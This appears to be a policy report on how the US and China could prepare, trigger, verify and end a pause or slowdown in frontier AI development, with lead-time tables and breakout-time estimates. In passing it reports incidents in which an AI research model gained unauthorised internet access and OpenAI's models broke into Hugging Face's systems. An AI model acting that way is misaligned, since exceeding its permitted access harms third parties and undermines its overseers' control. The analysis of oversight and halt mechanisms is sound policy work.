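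| Plan A | A US–China deal, chip registry and checks on computing work | Inference only, then limited training | Internationally |
| IFP | Transparency, a verification consortium and a verifiable data center | A shift of compute and staff away from the riskiest research | In the United States, with preparations for talks |
| Amodei | Evaluators, audits and government power to block models | Waiting periods and capability thresholds | At one company, then in democracies, then with China |

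### A halt or a slower pace

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed the last of these. The first reason would make a pause infeasible if China refused to join. The other two explain only why he doesn't want a pause, so his argument doesn't settle whether two willing governments could enforce one.

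Amodei makes a better argument about timing in his September essay. He contends that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This argument counts against an emergency shutdown that takes current models away from safety researchers, but not against a pause that forbids new training and lets them keep studying existing models.

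IFP's version of pacing is milder still. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. When a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that work into serving customers, developing applications or making AI research safer. IFP accepts that AI could still improve under this scheme much faster than it does today.

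The brakes that Amodei proposes would buy less time than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts them through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period, proposed for law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
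| 14-day waiting period, adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Even these figures hold only if the waiting period applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by releasing many small upgrades.

Anthropic has put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Lifland's modeling suggests that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while pretraining waits, so the company starts its next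 run with better methods.

### Domestic or international first

Plan A puts the international deal before serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project has since become more open to the opposite order. Its post *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the United States could regulate its own companies first and extend the rules to other countries later. Part of the reasoning is that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models.

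A domestic slowdown needs no treaty or Chinese inspectors, so the government could put one in place far sooner. It would still need government backing, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws nonetheless urge the leading companies to pace development together.

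How much time a domestic slowdown can add depends on the American lead over China. According to Parekh, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies must keep the lead, six to twelve months is roughly the longest they can delay, which is less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. He would make up the difference with tighter export controls. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI, and concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China.

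He would prefer the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before the verification system is built, to gain time and show China that it was serious. It would then negotiate either Plan A or "Plan S", the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China by other means. This order makes sense if timelines are too short to finish the verification system before the milestone. The pause would have to rely on inspectors and company records from the first day, because nothing better exists yet.

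### A small working example at OpenAI

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

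The episode had a trigger, a decision, a stop and a restart, and it shows that a large AI company can interrupt its most valuable work for 11 days and recover. The 35 seconds is also useful to know, because an authority that could send orders to such a system would not need to send technicians to cut the power.

As a public mechanism, though, it leaves out nearly all the hard parts of enforcement. OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart, and its decision didn't bind any other company. Stopping a job's output also doesn't prove to a rival that the chips are idle or that the same work isn't running elsewhere. To make this part of a pause, a government would need the legal power to order a halt, inspectors or instruments to confirm the result, and the same arrangement at every other large developer.

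The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order, and recognizing the problem can take much longer. According to Nolan, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

### Who gives the order

Amodei would give the decision to a government agency. The agency could block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. He wants a well-defined procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret judgments. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but expects contested judgment calls to be unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

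A national agency can't order a pause in other countries. Scher and colleagues would give that decision to a council that could act only if the United States and China agreed. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a body with wider legitimacy that would work alongside the United Nations and could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Having more members would make the body's decisions easier to defend, but it would take longer to reach them.

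The voting rule may matter more than the membership. Suppose each of two governments has a 60% chance of recognizing a real danger in time, and their judgments are independent. The chance that a pause begins in time is 36% (0.6²) if both must agree to start it, and 84% (1 − 0.4²) if either can start it alone. The gap would be narrower in practice because the two governments would see much of the same evidence. A government that could start a pause alone might also use that power to hurt a rival who was ahead. A reasonable compromise would let either government order a short pause, perhaps 30 days, and require both to agree to extend it.

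Chips could be built with operating licenses that both governments must renew to keep the chips running. Either government could then stop AI development by refusing to renew, whereas a veto would otherwise let it continue. This would be the most reliable way to switch on a pause, but for the same reason the hardest to get companies and governments to accept.

### What would trigger it

A capability threshold switches the pause on when a model can do something the parties agreed in advance was too dangerous. It can start the pause before anyone gets hurt. People who disagree about how capable AI will become can also accept the same threshold, since those who doubt that AI will ever reach it expect to lose nothing.

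The trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level, because AI keeps improving while officials test models and make decisions. If the parties use METR's time horizon as the measure, and it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the trigger should be no higher than:

dangerous level × 2^(−*d* / 3.6)

Here *d* is the longest possible delay, in months, between a model passing the trigger and the pause taking effect. Nobody knows what horizon is dangerous, but suppose it is 2,000 hours. If inspectors test models every three months and governments need another two months to act, *d* is five months and the trigger should be about 760 hours. ErnestScribbler found that horizon estimates could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Allowing for that lowers the trigger to about 330 hours, which the best public models would pass around the end of 2027 at the current pace.

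Companies have strong reasons to interpret their own risk thresholds generously, so someone else should measure whether an AI has crossed them. Experience with these thresholds has been discouraging. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that line, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. According to Constantin, Anthropic has said that its AI meets the company's own threshold for dramatically speeding up research. The main step Anthropic took directly against that danger was the 14-day waiting period, announced some weeks later.

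Incidents are harder to explain away than test scores, and unlike test scores, they prove that the danger is real. The attack on Hugging Face led to the employees' statement within about a week, and a much smaller incident was enough to prompt OpenAI's September pause. But a pause that starts only after serious damage may come too late, since the first serious incident might be one that nobody can contain. Companies would also have a reason to hide incidents if every reported one could start a pause, so the rule would need whistleblower protection and inspectors who can find incidents without the company's help.

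### Borrowing breakout time from the Iran deal

The 2015 Iran deal handled a similar problem by limiting how quickly Iran could cheat. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran would need two to three months to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, a period known as breakout time. The deal cut Iran's working centrifuges and stock of enriched uranium enough to raise the estimate to at least a year, which gave other governments time to notice a violation and respond.

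In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be the time a hidden project needs to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. For a project limited by compute, a rough estimate is:

breakout time = operations needed / (hidden chips × useful operations per second per chip)

Suppose training a dangerous AI takes as much computation as Grok 4 did, 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, about the size at which detection becomes unreliable, would need four years to finish the training, while one with 100,000 would need less than five months.

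The margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year, the smaller site's breakout time drops from four years to 16 months after one year and to about five months after two. An agreement that promised a breakout time of at least two years would stop meeting that standard in less than eight months. To restore the margin, governments could tighten the limits on chips, restrict research on algorithms, or order companies to delete their strongest models, which a violator could use to speed up its research, though governments couldn't recall models whose weights are already public.

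Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear weapons, because inspectors know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs but nobody knows how many operations dangerous AI needs. If the guess for AI is off by a factor of ten, the breakout time is too. The formula also doesn't account for AI that speeds up AI research, which makes later progress faster than earlier progress. Planners who want to be confident of one actual year should therefore aim for a calculated breakout time of two or three years.

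Breakout time is better for deciding how strict a pause must be than when to start it. A capability threshold is a better starting trigger if it is set early and outsiders measure it. A serious incident could serve as a backup.

### How a pause ends

Companies and governments will be more willing to start a pause if they know how it could end. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Barnett and Scher also require confidence in safety. Neither proposal gives a test that could settle whether its safety condition has been met, so a pause could continue for years because experts disagree.

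Waiting periods avoid this problem by ending automatically. But they also end if nobody has learned anything, so Amodei would let the responsible agency lengthen them substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also get longer over time.

Developers could instead apply to restart one kind of work by showing that it is safe, while everything else stays paused. Plan A follows this pattern by allowing inference before training. This approach requires verification that can distinguish kinds of work, which is the slowest part of the system to build. With today's tools, governments would mostly have to either keep a data center off or trust inspectors to watch what it does.

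### Whether an unused option is worth having

Building the system costs money even if nobody orders a pause. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures work, commented on the need for planning when he signed the employees' statement. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan how to do it "would be negligent" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

The early steps cost little compared with the AI industry's spending. CAISI's proposed budget of $84 million would buy 28 racks of AI chips at $3 million each. IFP also favors measures that are useful even if automated research turns out to be slow or harmless, such as better security for model weights and more reliable information about AI capabilities. The 1996 nuclear test ban is still not in force, but its monitoring network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea announced.

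An unused system also decays. Inspectors leave, new chips need new equipment, and attackers find weaknesses in the old checks. Governments would have to keep paying for maintenance. To know whether the system still worked, they would also have to run regular drills, in which companies stop real computing jobs and inspectors confirm that they stopped.

### Whether preparation replaces action

Politicians and companies may find it comfortable to support an option and never use it. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, and his colleagues object that Anthropic's June proposals did not amount to a call for a pause. He thinks that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, and that rules on how companies deploy it would not address the catastrophic risks. MIRI's Nate Soares similarly thinks the employees' statement plays down how many experts fear that AI could destroy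 civilization.

Amodei conceded part of this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on policies that keep options open because nothing more seemed possible, but that those policies "are not enough".

Mowshowitz defends the statement by arguing that more explicit wording would have lost it important signatures. He is probably right, since OpenAI endorsed it while placing the need to slow down in the future. Public agreement among rivals is useful, but a promise to prepare is hard to distinguish from putting off a decision unless it comes with a budget, dates and a trigger. The statement has none of these, while IFP's proposals at least include a budget for CAISI. Anthropic's delay required an immediate sacrifice, even if it gained little time.

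### Repression and incumbents

A government that can locate every large group of chips, read company messages and switch off data centers could also use those powers against its critics. Barnett and Scher rate their off switch as medium-risk for locking in a harmful political order, though low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war. They still consider it better than a race by the US government to build advanced AI and control it alone, which they rate as high-risk for lock-in.

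One of IFP's five criteria for new policies is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse. The simplest safeguard is to regulate only very large clusters, which only a few big companies and governments own. This helps less under a stricter pause that covers smaller clusters. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, for example, would put many universities and small companies under inspection.

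Governments can already abuse their power over AI without any system for enforcing a pause. By July 2026 the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some frontier models and releasing others with few published rules, as Nolan describes. A law would give officials less discretion than they have now if it stated who can order a pause, on what evidence and for how long, and provided for court review.

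Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their position. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that a slower pace would be strategically useful for them, whether or not they are sincere. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. A companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), adds that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties, a power private evaluators lack.

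Karpf's point about penalties is a good reason to give the switch to a government. Whether the rules would favor incumbents depends on how they work. A license that every developer must buy would favor companies with large legal departments. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a waiting period would hold back the leader most, giving its rivals time to catch up. A freeze on new data centers would leave today's owners with most of the world's compute, and a long pause could do the same unless the agreement dealt with ownership.

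### Those who want a pause at once, and those who want none

Some people think preparing first is already too slow. The statistician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver needs to stop rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous AI, which he considers generous. Anthropic's waiting period of 14 days per generation would then add 84 days.

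The case for stopping now depends on how soon a dangerous model could be built. If one could arrive in 2027, a pause that depends on inspectors and company records is better than a verified one that comes too late. If the danger is ten years away, an immediate pause would sacrifice large medical and economic benefits, and the public might lose patience with it before it was needed. A government that is unsure could stop the largest new training runs for a few months, which would test its inspectors and show whether China was willing to do the same.

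Others oppose any slowdown. Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the employees' statement the day it appeared, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralized control was the greater danger. Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's September essay. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Parekh writes that the US government then called the idea a hoax.

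Zuckerberg's concern about central control applies more to a permanent system than to a temporary pause, and governments could partly address it with expiry dates and court review. But a chip registry and a verification program need a willing government long before a pause begins, so resistance in Washington delays the preparations as well as the pause.

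## Adding up the lead times, and the argument that it is too late

A pause can begin only when the slowest chain of preparations is complete. The schedule below is this report's own calculation. Its lead times are in months from the day the American and Chinese governments both want an agreement and are ready to pay for it. The low values assume a crisis and emergency powers, and the high values assume ordinary procedures.

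| Step (months) | Emergency shutdown | Inspected slowdown | Verified operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Under 1 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| Recruit and clear inspectors | None at first | 6 to 12 | 6 to 12 |
| Develop and harden technical checks | None | None | 18 to 24 |
| Agree on terms | Under 1 to 3 | 6 to 24 | 24 to 36 |
| Put the agreement into effect at the sites | Under 1 to 2 | 1 to 12 | 6 to 12 |
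| **Total along the critical path** | **1 to 8** | **7 to 36** | **30 to 48** |

The work in the first four rows can happen at the same time. The work in the last row has to wait, because neither government will let in the other's inspectors or equipment before they have agreed on terms. The total is therefore the longest lead time in the first four rows plus the lead time in the last. The slow shutdown is an exception because operators can switch off each site as soon as officials find it, so that case ends when the registry is complete.

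In the other columns, the talks take at least as long as any engineering or recruiting task. More money for engineering would therefore do little to bring verified operation forward unless the talks also got shorter.

Actual lead times could exceed the high values. Writing the rules for access to private offices through the ordinary process could add as much as three years to the lead time for an inspected slowdown. The last column also assumes that both governments accept equipment fitted to existing chips. If either insisted on new chips with stronger security, the chips could take longer than the talks. Scher and Thiergart put the lead time at two to five years, including the time it takes the new chips to spread through the world's stock.

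Subtracting these totals from a deadline gives the time left over for delay in deciding and for a safety margin. A negative number means that the system comes too late:

| Deadline | Emergency shutdown | Inspected slowdown | Verified operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 to 11 months | −24 to 5 | −36 to −18 |
| 2 years | 16 to 23 | −12 to 17 | −24 to −6 |
| 4 years | 40 to 47 | 12 to 41 | 0 to 18 |
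| 8 years | 88 to 95 | 60 to 89 | 48 to 66 |

With a one-year deadline, a shutdown is the only grade that governments could count on. With two years, an inspected slowdown is possible if the talks go quickly. With four years, after allowing six months for indecision and a six-month margin, the fast schedule for verified operation has six months to spare and the slow one is a year late.

### What building early saves

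Suppose an AI incident in month 18 convinces both governments that they need a pause. Talks take 9 months, developing the technical checks takes 18, and installing them takes 6. Engineers and negotiators work at the same time, so enforcement starts in month:

18 + (the longer of talks and development) + installation

With nothing built in advance, the total is 18 + 18 + 6 months, or month 42. If the engineers had finished before the incident, it would be 18 + 9 + 6, or month 33. Doing 18 months of work early saves only 9 months, because the talks then become the bottleneck.

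Other preparations change the result in ways that are easy to misjudge:

| Ready before the incident | Enforcement starts | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 42 | 0 |
| Agreed text only | Month 42 | 0 |
| Technology only | Month 33 | 9 |
| Technology, already installed | Month 27 | 15 |
| Technology and agreed text | Month 24 | 18 |
| Technology, agreed text and installation | Month 18 | 24 |

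Having an agreed text saves nine months if the technology already exists, but no time if it doesn't, because everyone still has to wait for engineers to build it. In the last row, the leaders would still need days or weeks to sign the agreement and switch the system on.

How much development engineers need to do before talks begin depends on how long the talks will take, which nobody knows. If talks were certain to take nine months, engineers could do half the development beforehand and the rest during the talks. Finishing the technology beforehand would save 15 months if frightened leaders agreed in three months, but no time if they argued for two years. Early engineering is therefore most useful in a crisis that makes leaders move quickly. It could also shorten the talks, as the joint nuclear experiment of 1988 did by showing both sides that the measurements worked.

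Governments could draft an agreement without committing to it, and each could install equipment in its own data centers without admitting foreign inspectors. The harder cases are those where steps must happen in order and extra money in a crisis wouldn't help much. One example from Scher and Thiergart is a computing facility that both sides trust to re-run samples of work. It might need a new building in a neutral country, and the two governments might have to collaborate for years before both were confident that no supplier had planted a weakness in its hardware. Protecting model weights against the most capable states could also take many years. If a state steals the weights before then, inspectors may lose their only chance to monitor how anyone uses that model.

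### The case that it is too late

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Free Beacon, says that "the pausers" are "already too late." Its main evidence is that Chinese hackers have attacked Taiwanese government websites with a hacking system built on an open-weight model, which anybody can download. It also notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognized five nuclear-armed states.

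Neither point is very strong. The attack shows that governments can't withdraw hacking tools that already exist, but a pause would be meant to prevent more dangerous ones. And four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned there could be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

The stronger argument that it is too late starts from forecasts that AI research will be automated in 2027. If those forecasts are right, the deadline is about a year away, and there is only time for a shutdown and the fastest possible inspections.

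Governments also seem unlikely to achieve the fast values. Leicht and Singer describe AI capabilities as moving "lightning fast" while most institutions move slowly. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that no US institution clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or talks with other countries about AI risk. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and other bodies have a stake in the subject, and none has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier AI risks. Even the choice of delegates can cause delays. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled because the two countries' political and technical representatives didn't match.

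Meanwhile, the system would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the number of chips needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 16 in 30 months and 81 in 48. Suppose 10,000 H100s could train a dangerous model on the day governments start building verified operation. About 640 could do the same if it took 30 months to get working, and about 120 if it took 48. Scher and Thiergart add that the performance per dollar of computing hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year. With both trends, a training run that costs $100 million at the start would cost about $3.3 million after 30 months and about $430,000 after 48.

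A state could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider replacing one data center of 100,000 H100s with 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Even if that raised the cost by 30%, a government that wanted to cheat could easily afford it.

The last part of the argument is that a rival won't wait. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) contends that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The leader may be just as unwilling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a country has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a temporary lead in AI to become permanent. If neither country will sign and it is too risky for either to stop alone, the schedule for building enforcement never starts.

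On this view, governments should limit the harm from AI instead of trying to stop it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues for controlling AI's most dangerous uses, because "knowledge, once spread, cannot be uninvented." The full title of the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) adds that the two countries can still make it safer.

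Some supporters of a pause are hardly more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that the world adopts Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. But a low chance that governments will act is different from a lack of time to act, and several replies rely on that distinction.

### A crude pause as a bridge

The most direct reply to the argument that it is too late is that enforcement doesn't have to be precise. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that governments could stop all AGI development at any time by seizing or destroying every chip that can train a model. They need verification only if they want to permit some uses and forbid others.

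The order that made Anthropic disable its most capable models in June 2026 supports this reply, although the Australian Institute of International Affairs cites it in arguing against trying to stop AI. The order was crude, but it took effect without any new technology. It was also limited, since Anthropic noted that other companies' systems had the same vulnerability.

The weakness of crude enforcement is how disruptive it would be. IFP warns that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, and the AI Futures Project thinks that without preparation, each country might have to switch off the large majority of its AI chips for a time. Leaders would have to agree to that disruption and sustain it until better methods were ready.

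In the fast case, data centers would be shut down for six months, from the start of the shutdown in month 1 until inspectors let some work resume in month 7. In the slow case, most AI would be offline for 28 months, from the completion of the shutdown in month 8 until inspections begin in month 36. Few governments could sustain that while negotiators argued about access. A shutdown can therefore fill the time before inspections only if the inspectors are nearly ready when it starts.

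Inspections can in turn cover the period until verified operation is possible. AI Frontiers makes this argument against people who think a slowdown must wait for years of research. It argues that the deadline is not fixed, because a slowdown postpones the milestone and allows more preparation. The Center for American Progress argues that efforts to control AI are short of time more than of chips, energy or money. MIRI adds that a slowdown might let the people who test AI models catch up with what the models can do.

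The slowdown has to be strong enough to cover the gap. If the milestone would arrive in month *D* at full speed, the slowdown starts in month *S*, and verified operation is ready in month *V*, the pace of progress during the slowdown can be at most:

(*D* − *S*) / (*V* − *S*)

With the fast schedule, *S* is 7 months and *V* is 30 months. If the milestone is 12 months away at normal speed, five months' worth of progress has to last 23 months, so AI can advance at no more than 22% of its normal speed. If the milestone is 24 months away, the limit is 74%. If verified operation takes 48 months instead of 30, the limits fall to 12% and 41%.

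A mild slowdown could therefore provide enough time if the deadline is two years away, but a one-year deadline would require something close to a halt. The short waiting periods that Amodei proposes would be nowhere near enough. If inspections took the full 36 months to begin, both deadlines would pass before the slowdown started.

A slowdown that collapses could also leave the world worse off than before. Companies would keep buying chips while it lasted. At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the world's stock of chips increases tenfold in two and a half years, which is about how long the fast schedule takes to reach verified operation. If the agreement then failed, developers could race ahead with ten times the compute. To remove that temptation, Kokotajlo wants data centers built after a deal to be destroyed if it breaks down. That would be hard to enforce, because the two governments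 would have stopped cooperating by then.

Neither bridge stops algorithms from improving. Scher and Thiergart note, in the inspectors' favor, that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips. If a pause aimed only to hold back the strongest AI at any given time, inspectors could concentrate on the largest chip owners. But if a fixed level of capability is dangerous, smaller owners will eventually reach it too.

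### Limits at home before a deal abroad

A government that can't get a rival to sign an agreement can still regulate its own companies. On this view, something useful can happen before China agrees. IFP thinks the United States might be able to enforce domestic limits today using only the threat of legal action, with no new technology. The AI Futures Project goes further and claims that the US government could require a slower pace now with "essentially no further preparation".

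Its simplest proposal is a temporary rule that companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. Data centers would keep running and earning money, but training would stop. Companies could still generate data for later use, and human researchers could still make existing models cheaper to run. A longer-lasting version would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Alternatively, companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

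These limits would gain about a year. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would take longer to catch up without new American models to learn from. *America First* raises the possibility that slowing American models might slow the whole world almost as well as a treaty, and take effect much sooner. It calls this speculation and offers mainly "a few interesting tweets" as evidence that Chinese progress depends on American models. Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American companies now use, which suggests that they could make some progress on their own.

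Even a year would be useful, because the fast schedule for inspections takes seven months, which would leave five for delay and a safety margin. But a year isn't enough for the slow schedule or for verified operation, so domestic limits work only as the start of something larger, and this is the reply's greatest weakness. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, argues from game theory that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work, and if China used the year to catch up, Washington would probably lift the limits.

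Racing has a similar problem, however. As the AI Futures Project points out, American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a state, so China could steal superhuman AI shortly after the United States built it. Slowing down while improving security might preserve more of the lead. Salib wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to push China toward a mutual deal. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, or it might confirm Chinese suspicions that a slowdown is meant to contain it.

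Congress may also have more public support than its record suggests. josefely cites an early October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow.

### If the deadline is later than it looks

The forecasts could also be wrong. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be one, two, four or eight years away. If work on verified operation began today, even the slow schedule would meet the four- and eight-year deadlines, a 50% chance of being ready in time. If governments waited six months, the slow schedule would meet only the eight-year deadline, a 25% chance. The same delay would cut the chance that the fastest inspected slowdown is ready in time from 100% to 75%.

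This reply depends on short timelines being uncertain, and few forecasters claim they are certain. It is a good reason to start on the slow parts even if they will probably be late. But the slow parts won't offer any protection if the milestone arrives next year, and they compete with the fast parts for people. IFP counts barely 50 people in the world who work on technical verification. If all of them spent 2027 on equipment for 2030, nobody would be helping inspectors prepare for a crisis before then. A government that took both short and long timelines seriously would assign most of the current experts to inspections and simple retrofits, and hire new people for the long projects.

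### Whether AI could shorten the work

AI would speed up programming more than factories and physical tests. Suppose research and programming take up half of the 18 months of development in the earlier example, and AI makes them three times as fast. Development then takes 12 months, and enforcement starts in month 36 instead of month 42. If AI could do that half instantly, development would take nine months and enforcement would start in month 33. Shortening development further wouldn't make enforcement start sooner, because the talks also take nine months.

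The same AI would bring the deadline closer. If it doubled the speed of AI research, a milestone two years away would arrive in one, but the time needed to install equipment in thousands of racks would not halve. Unless developers use their best models for verification first, AI is likely to shorten the time available by more than it shortens the time needed to build enforcement.

Diplomacy would benefit less because it depends on what people are willing to accept. When asked how society would keep up with AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people, Kokotajlo said that human thinking would limit social progress, although AI assistants would help people change faster. An AI could draft a treaty in two languages overnight, but leaders, generals and legislatures would still have to decide whether to accept it.

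In Daley's account of the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. A better instrument might have narrowed the gap, but each government would still have had to choose its own limit.

Better analysis can even make an agreement harder to reach, because it lets inspectors learn more from the same data. An AI that can spot a forbidden training run in a data center's power records may also be able to work out how the company trains its models. Daley warns that each improvement in detection gives the inspected country more reason to restrict access. IFP describes a possible remedy, in which an AI inspector examines the secret data, reports only whether the company broke the rules, and then has its memory wiped. But both governments would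 have to trust the same AI, and agreeing on one could take as long as agreeing on human inspectors.

A different way of working might save more time than AI would. Kokotajlo expects Plan A to be more like American and Soviet cooperation during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, than like a treaty that two delegations sign before going home. Officials working that way could open some sites to inspectors while others were still negotiating the rest, so the last row of the schedule would overlap with the talks. The wartime allies had a common enemy, though, and knew which departments were in charge. Washington and Beijing would first have to settle which of their agencies should be in charge.
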